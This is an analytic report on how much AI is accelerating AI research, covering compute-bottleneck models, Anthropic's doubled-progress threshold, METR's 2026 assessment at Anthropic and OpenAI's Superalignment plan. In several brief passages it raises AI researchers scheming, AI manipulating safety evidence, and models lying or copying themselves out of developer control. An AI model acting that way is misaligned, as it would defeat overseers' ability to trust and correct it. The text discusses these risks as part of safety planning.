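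These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson gets his own range by thinking about the ceiling directly. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress by less than 10 times, and somewhat implausible that it would do so by less than 30. This is an intuition about the point in dispute, and he admits that a sceptic could just accept a low ceiling.

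Davidson's most interesting reply is that chips matter only because they run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the input that was supposed to be fixed also grows. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway. This is strong evidence against a rigid bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, because companies hired many more researchers over the same period and their work could have made up for the missing experiments.

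Economists have also tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more strongly companies should have shifted towards it. The 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek give an elasticity of 2.58, which means there is no ceiling.

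Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, since these experiments need more computing power as models grow. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

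So the same data suggest either no bottleneck or a total one. The figure near zero is probably less reliable, because Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The figure of 2.58 is also questionable, because if raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so much.

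Small experiments may miss what matters in large models. Aschenbrenner cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one example of a breakthrough that needed little compute, since its inventors trained it on eight chips in a few days. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, describes the transformer as a breakthrough whose advantage appears only at large scale. These descriptions are compatible because a small experiment can show that a design works without revealing that it will be far better than its rivals in a model thousands of times larger. AI researchers with little compute for each experiment could therefore discard some of their best ideas.

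### Forethought's probabilities and Erdil's doubts

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block a software explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. He finds that the pace differs little between elasticities of 0.83 and 1 until AI does about 100,000 times as much research work as humans. He very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance of gaining five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, which is almost exactly the event Aschenbrenner considers probable.

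In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60% that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, which came partly from growing computing power, so ten of them represent more progress than the ten years of algorithmic progress in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

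Their simulation combines *r* with the size of the initial speed-up and how much more efficient algorithms could become before reaching their limits. Nobody has data on those limits. Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and he calls the results especially speculative. In a discussion of the paper, he agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Tillman doubts one estimate of the limits, based on the relationship between a model's size and the data it learns from. That estimate implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

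Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to help run Epoch AI, is among the best-known sceptics. In a November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said they differed mainly in how far they believed in a software-only singularity. He described this as AI making so much better use of a fixed pool of computing power and data that the feedback continues for many orders of magnitude, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

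Erdil's figure is within or close to Davidson's range, although Davidson is usually on the other side of the argument. Their definitions differ, and Davidson gives no deadline, but both consider a decade of progress within a year a serious possibility, though less likely than not. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected human-level AI to take another three decades, but his median date for full automation is now 2040. Patel's views have shifted further. Two weeks before the debate, his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicted that automated research would compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

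### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought's broadest claim is about technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even without a software explosion, and even if computing power soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. Amodei forecasts the same tenfold compression for biology.

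They start from the growth of AI's cognitive labour, the amount of thinking that AI systems can do in total. It is increasing more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few per cent. Their model of research resembles the one behind *r*:

**growth of technology ∝ (cognitive labour^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β**

Here λ adjusts for duplicated work, and β for ideas becoming harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the weight of 0.7 from American data, in which staff account for about 70% of research and development spending.

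A rough example shows why the result seems so robust. Suppose human research effort would have grown by 4% a year, making it about 50 times as large after a century. To make the last of that century's discoveries ten times faster, research effort must be about 500 times today's level (50 × 10). If nobody duplicates work and laboratories don't grow, this requires about 7,000 times as much cognitive labour. If cognitive labour grows twentyfold a year, that takes three years.

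The weakest point is the 0.7. It is a share of spending in research as people do it now, with a normal amount of equipment for each scientist, so it is poor evidence for what would happen if each laboratory had 7,000 times as much thinking behind it. If thinking and experiments are complements, output reaches a ceiling, as in the compute dispute, and most technologies depend on slower experiments than AI does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to set off rapid industrial growth, which would supply more equipment, but factories and laboratories take time to build. They also accept that extra research effort could take a few years to produce new technology, which they think would delay the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it.

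### The authors' own dates

In 2024 Aschenbrenner called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". On his fast path, superintelligence follows in 2028. He also described a slower path, in which the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate.

| Period | What AI can do | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5–2x |
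| 2027/28 | More than 90% of AI research | at least 3x |
| 2028/29 | All of AI research | at least 10x, leading to superintelligence |

The slower path has held up well so far. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is at the top of the path's range for 2026/27. This supports Aschenbrenner's dates more than his tenfold figure. A company can reach 2x while people still make the important decisions and compute is only a mild constraint. The dispute over bottlenecks is about what happens after that.

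MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the acceleration they forecast "may well begin before the decade is out". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, which means 2028 to 2030. A century of progress would then be complete between about 2038 and 2040, or a few years later with the lags they allow for. These dates are consistent, but the forecast can't be tested for years. Davidson gives no date for his 10–40% figure, so it can't be disproved by a deadline passing.

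Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on similar growth models. It treats accelerating progress as plausible once AI automates research, and warns that people might then have very little time to notice and fix problems. But it gives no multiplier, so readers can't use it to calculate how many years of alignment research would fit into the time available.

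Aschenbrenner's slower path does allow that calculation, if we assume that alignment research speeds up as much as AI research and that the early window lasts until full automation. A year at 2x and then a year at 3x gives five years of work, half of the ten in the earlier example. The other five years would take six months at 10x, but by then the AI researchers might be able to scheme successfully. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be far better than people at coding and other easily trained skills by the time it can do a researcher's whole job. Developers would therefore have to align systems that are superhuman in many fields before they could trust even the first fully automated researchers.

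## Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress and METR's measurement of it

Aschenbrenner and Forethought forecast speed-ups that nobody can yet observe. Anthropic has defined a much smaller speed-up, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, as a warning threshold. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks at the company trying to measure how fast its models were improving. METR's estimate is the best evidence so far of how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company, although outsiders can't check most of what it is based on.

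### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to test. Faster AI research could also very quickly bring on all the other dangers the policy covers.

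Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of these cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably involve the automation of AI research.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration.

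The threshold requires a large speedup but sets a low standard of proof. It is met if Anthropic expects progress to double, even if it hasn't yet seen that happen, and has a plausible case that AI is a substantial cause.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubled progress means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply effective compute by 81. If compute keeps growing only threefold a year, algorithms must supply the rest:

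**81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3**

In this example, AI that speeds up only software has to triple the pace of software progress, fitting three ordinary years of algorithmic progress into one, to double the overall pace of AI progress. The increase in researchers' productivity has to be larger still, and Anthropic warns readers not to confuse doubled progress with doubled productivity.

Earlier versions of the policy were vaguer. In March 2025, Anthropic distinguished AI that could fully automate entry-level research from AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0, from February 2026, described a doubled rate as compressing two years of progress into one. After readers pointed out that the language could be clearer, Anthropic added a fuller definition in April, which it said did not significantly change the substance.

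The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3 has no automatic stop. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

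By the time AI reaches the threshold for automated research, Anthropic now plans to have central records of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It also plans regular alignment assessments that include looking inside its models, ambitious security research projects, and risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, before the threshold was met.

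Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by a powerful state can't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, that no insider, including the chief executive, can either, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals. By then AI might be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so Anthropic recommends allowing for the possibility that it has manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". OpenAI's policy requires a halt at five times the 2024 pace until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is lower, but crossing it leads to more monitoring and disclosure rather than a halt.

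### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

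METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses the same method but adds its internal benchmarks.

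| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because a slightly better model can solve many more tasks if they are all about equally hard, so the same improvement can look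 large on one scale and small on another.

The 1.4x is harder to interpret. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Alternatively, it suggests, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9x may still be right for Anthropic.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in the trend. In April 2026, Anthropic's analysis gave an acceleration of 1.86x if the trend changed with its model Opus 4.5, but 4.28x if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. This sensitivity to the starting point shows that the result depends on very few models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump with Mythos Preview, with no change in the trend, could still explain the data from public models alone.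 The internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The baseline could still exaggerate the change, because Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. But the industry as a whole progressed quickly during the baseline period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. Almost all of METR's baseline falls after that. If Anthropic followed the same trend, its pace in 2026 was about 3.6 times the pace of 2022–2024 (1.9 × 1.9).

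Epoch AI's finding also shows that progress can almost double without automated research. A new way of training models was probably enough to cause the speedup in 2024, so a faster trend alone can't show that AI caused the acceleration in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, a pace of 1.9x consists of a baseline of 1, about 0.7 from AI and about 0.2 from everything else. AI alone would not double progress in that case, though Anthropic's threshold doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

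In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, most of AI's contribution to the speed-up seems to come from people working with it rather than from AI working alone.

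Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this important finding is weaker because outsiders can't see the analysis behind it.

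Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team wasn't unanimous, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

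There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some in future if it criticises redactions. It also worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

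### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra first separates software from computing power. Training compute has not started growing faster, so software must account for the whole acceleration. On reasonable assumptions, software progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. The upper figure matches Anthropic's footnote, and the lower follows if software makes up two-thirds of progress. Cotra widens the range to 2–3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

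The next step uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, so the labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up:

**labour uplift = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9**

The uplift depends heavily on the weights. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, equal weights give an uplift of about 6x. Redwood Research finds labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A weight of 0.3 would give an uplift of about 21x, and a weight of 0.7 would give less than 4x.

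Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may have to be about 10x after several months of faster progress, though a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

That final correction may be too small. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year but has advanced 2.5 times as fast for six months. Software is then nine months ahead of schedule and about 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. The returns to research effort, *r*, determine how much harder further progress has become. With fixed compute and an *r* of 2, keeping up the pace takes 2.3 times as much labour as it did at the start, so the uplift has to rise from about 6x to 14x. With an *r* of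 1, which is close to recent estimates, the uplift has to exceed 30x.

Even Anthropic's staff don't report a speed-up of 30x. If *r* is near 1, something else must explain the gap. Causes other than AI may account for more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or, as Davidson argues, better algorithms may mean that experiments need less compute, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. The acceleration could also be smaller than 2x. Cotra's 10x is a reasonable central guess, but the formula gives almost anything from 3x to 30x for inputs that are hard to rule out.

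Cotra stresses that a 10x uplift means everyone at Anthropic doing everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. She doubts that the company could have matched that by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### What researchers report and what their code suggests

In October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to estimate how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as fast, which is similar to Cotra's figure. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

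Reported uplift has risen quickly. In late 2025, Anthropic published a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users for Opus 4.5. In April 2026, its figure for Mythos Preview was 4x. The surveys may have had different respondents and questions, so the rise from 2x to 12x doesn't show that AI became six times as useful.

Researchers doubted these figures from the start. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, suspected that the reports in the Opus 4.5 survey were inflated. Wijk wrote that, taken at face value, they would mean that even the most aggressive scenarios, such as AI 2027, had underestimated progress. Redwood Research wanted to know the exact questions in the Mythos Preview survey and how long people had spent answering them. It suggested that Anthropic either explain how senior researchers saw the speed-up or say plainly that the survey meant little.

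METR distrusts such reports partly because the developers in its early-2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR also found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. Developers in METR's follow-up trial were reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most will understate AI's effect, so figures from recent trials may be too low, while those from surveys are probably too high.

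Code output is a more objective measure. Kwa estimates a labour uplift of 2.5x to 2.8x from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. The higher figure is the square root of 8, because Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. At 70% of their time the same formula gives 4.3x, and at 30% it gives 1.9x. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader reported that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that about the same share of them turn out to be good. In that case, more code leads to more good ideas only because the team can test more ideas.

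The table converts each estimate into the others' terms so that they can be compared. The conversions weight labour and compute equally, attribute between half and two-thirds of overall progress to software, and ignore diminishing returns.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall capabilities progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code output, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5–2.8x (Kwa) | 1.3–1.5x (calculated) |
| Index with all developers' models | 2.6–3.2x (calculated) | 1.4x (METR) |
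| Index in METR's main analysis | 5.5–7.8x (calculated) | 1.9x (METR) |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12x (staff) | 2.2–2.6x (calculated) |

Kwa's figure fits METR's lowest headline estimate, and the staff polls fit a figure slightly above its main one. Part of the gap may be real, because the code predates the polls by several months and Anthropic's models improved in between. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which was probably too cautious by October. But the agreement between Cotra's 10x and the staff's 12x doesn't strongly confirm either. Cotra's figure would fall to about 3x if overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, and people who misjudge their own speed can still arrive at a plausible average.

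### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its policy. In the February 2026 report, it judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it, objecting in part that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

That possibility had become the main question by 14 August, when Anthropic published its next report. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day, found that it was noticeably less confident in this rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models did too well on them for the tests to rule much out. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported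 that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

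The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could have known in August whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. The public wording was defensible as a central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

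By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In early November it said in its S-1, the filing that American regulators require before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as much as one it has observed. That is sensible for a warning threshold, since waiting for proof would delay the response until the acceleration was well under way. The rule also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without saying that its August statement had been wrong or that its current models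 had doubled the pace of progress.

In less than three months, Anthropic's position changed from "not yet" to having met the threshold. Much of its disagreement with METR was about which evidence should count, since METR relied on what had already happened and Anthropic on what it expected next. Neither has published enough for outsiders to tell in which month progress doubled, if it has.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

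By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

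Both companies may be right about themselves. Anthropic may have better coding models, or may have reorganised its research around them sooner. The 88% fits an organisation in which AI writes the code but people remain the bottleneck, which is another reason not to infer a speed-up from a share of code. Google DeepMind attributes Argon's score to computing power, which also suggests a difference from Anthropic, where METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

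A steady trend can also hide a lot of help from AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying some of it. In that case, progress would have slowed without AI. Anthropic's threshold partly allows for this, because it compares progress with the rate the company would expect without AI as well as with past rates, but nobody can directly observe what the rate would be without AI.

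Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, named recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). That could be true without the trend having sped up, and without a figure the remark is weaker evidence than the October index. The steady trend and METR's 1.4x for all developers' models are still reasons not to assume that every leading company has doubled its pace.

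### From two to ten

A measured doubling of progress makes some claims of a tenfold speed-up believable, but others are still far from being met. The table shows how much labour uplift each claim would require under the same simple assumptions of equal weights on labour and compute and no diminishing returns.

| Speed-up | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|
| Overall progress doubles (Anthropic's threshold) | 6–9x |
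| Overall progress goes 5 times as fast (OpenAI's threshold) | 50–80x |
| Software progress goes 10 times as fast (Aschenbrenner) | 100x |
| Overall progress goes 10 times as fast | 210–360x |
| Software progress goes 25 times as fast (AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher) | 625x |

If Cotra is right, a tenfold labour uplift already exists at one company. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress in a year would then require another tenfold increase, and a decade of overall progress in a year would require one of 20 to 35 times. The formula isn't reliable for uplifts this large, and if labour and compute are complements, even unlimited labour may not be enough. METR's result can't settle whether they are complements, because a two- to threefold software speed-up is possible at almost every elasticity that Epoch AI and Davidson have proposed.

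The result counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, which would raise overall progress to about 1.5 to 1.7 times its old rate. METR's main estimate exceeds that range, though its lower estimates do not. Progress also seems to have accelerated while people still directed the most important work, so the companies have not yet seen what full automation would add.

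The uplift's growth rate matters more than its present size. If the uplift had risen from 2x to 12x in about a year, the same growth rate would bring it to 100x after roughly another 14 months. That calculation depends entirely on self-reports that METR distrusts. Cotra also finds that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters, including the AI 2027 team, moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment. But METR measured one year at one company, and a pace that has doubled can level off instead of doubling again. After the near-doubling that Epoch AI found in 2024, progress was fairly steady for more than a year.

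Alignment research may have gained less or more than METR's estimate suggests, because the estimate covers well-specified tasks with results that people or programs can grade. Such tasks make up a good deal of capabilities research but much less of alignment research. How Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety is also unknown. Anthropic had agreed that METR would check this, but dropped the plan halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

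If alignment research has only doubled in pace, a one-year early window would contain two of the ten years of work in the earlier example. If safety researchers have the full 10x labour uplift, any of their work that needs almost no compute could go nearly ten times as fast while people still direct the AI. But the work that needs the least compute is mostly conceptual, and people are worst at judging whether conceptual work is right.

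## OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment target and the 2026 tests of automated alignment researchers

In 2023, OpenAI planned to hand alignment research to AI, three years before METR measured any acceleration at Anthropic. That July it launched a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

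### The four-year plan

OpenAI trained its models on people's judgements of their answers, but people can't reliably judge the work of an AI much smarter than they are. The Superalignment team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that carries out alignment research with little or no human direction. The system would be roughly as good as a human researcher, and OpenAI would run it on a vast amount of computing power, have it work out how to align a smarter successor, and repeat the process.

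OpenAI also needed reasons to trust the first such system. It planned to use AI to help people judge work that they couldn't check alone, an approach called scalable oversight. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave and test whether it could detect them with its methods. OpenAI would consider the problem solved only when the evidence convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

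Leike gave a schedule in an AXRP interview that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). By mid-2025 the team would know which techniques could align the automated researcher, and by mid-2026 it would have mostly finished building it. That left one year for the AI to help solve the rest. If ten years of work remained, the AI would have to speed up alignment research tenfold on average. Leike said that AI might not be good enough by then, in which case the project would take longer but be less urgent.

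He wanted a useful and trustworthy system, even if that made it less capable than it could have been. To try to measure the early window directly, the team would compare a model's usefulness for alignment research with its ability to lie consistently or copy itself out of OpenAI's control.

Leike also argued that automation would help alignment more than capabilities, because far fewer people worked on alignment. If 100 people worked on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and each field gained 10,000 AI researchers, the alignment workforce would be about 100 times its original size and the capabilities workforce 11 times. But this assumes that developers give both fields the same number of AI researchers, which depends on how they divide their computing power.

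### A thousand years of work every week

Leike gave his largest figure while discussing self-improving AI with Filan. He thought a fast takeoff, in which AI might get much better from week to week, was "reasonably likely", and that a good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers that do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". He gave no date or probability for this, so the figure describes what a fast takeoff might require and is not a forecast.

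Even a single thousand years a week is an enormous rate:

**1,000 years × 52 weeks in a year = 52,000 times the work of one researcher**

Treated as a speed-up, 52,000x would require AI to do about 99.998% of the work under Amdahl's law, even if AI did its share instantly. One person checking the results in a 40-hour week would have 2.4 minutes for each year of research. Earlier in the interview, Leike had spoken of automating 99% or 99.9% of tasks to get 10, 100 or 1,000 times the output. Automating 99.9% would give a speed-up of at most 1,000x, or about 19 years of work a week.

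The figure is more plausible as a head count. At human speed, 52,000 AI researchers would together do 1,000 years of work every week. That much labour is believable, since Leike imagined "millions of virtual human equivalents" and Aschenbrenner estimated 100 million for the chips of 2027.

But it won't necessarily bring results 52,000 times sooner, because, as Trammell describes, some work is duplicated and some steps have to be done in a fixed order. Leike himself pointed out that large training runs take months. Alignment researchers would have to wait for them too, to see how a technique worked on a new model.

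The table shows how far the figure might shrink if the 52,000 AI researchers replaced a team of 25 people. It uses two rough rules from earlier. The first raises the number of workers to the power 0.4. The second, which assumes fixed compute and equal weights, takes the square root of the labour uplift.

| Comparison | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Work done, compared with one researcher | 52,000x |
| Work done, compared with a team of 25 | 2,080x |
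| Equivalent increase in the team's speed | about 21x |
| Speed-up of progress with fixed compute | about 4.6x |

Neither rule is reliable for increases this large, but the direction is right. If 520 copies each worked at 100 times human speed instead, they would do the same amount of work, but the last figure would rise to about 18x. The last step would not apply to research that needs no experiments.

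### What became of the team and its deadline

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

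The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If the total had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.25% of the total by July 2027. At that share, OpenAI could have run hundreds of times as many AI researchers on capabilities as on alignment.

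The July 2027 deadline is now seven months away. On Leike's schedule, the automated alignment researcher should have been mostly ready by the middle of 2026. OpenAI announced only a research intern that September, and its date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, eight months after the original deadline for solving the whole problem. Meeting that deadline looks very unlikely, since weaker AI systems would have to do the work and other researchers would have to agree that they had succeeded. Leike said in 2023 that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

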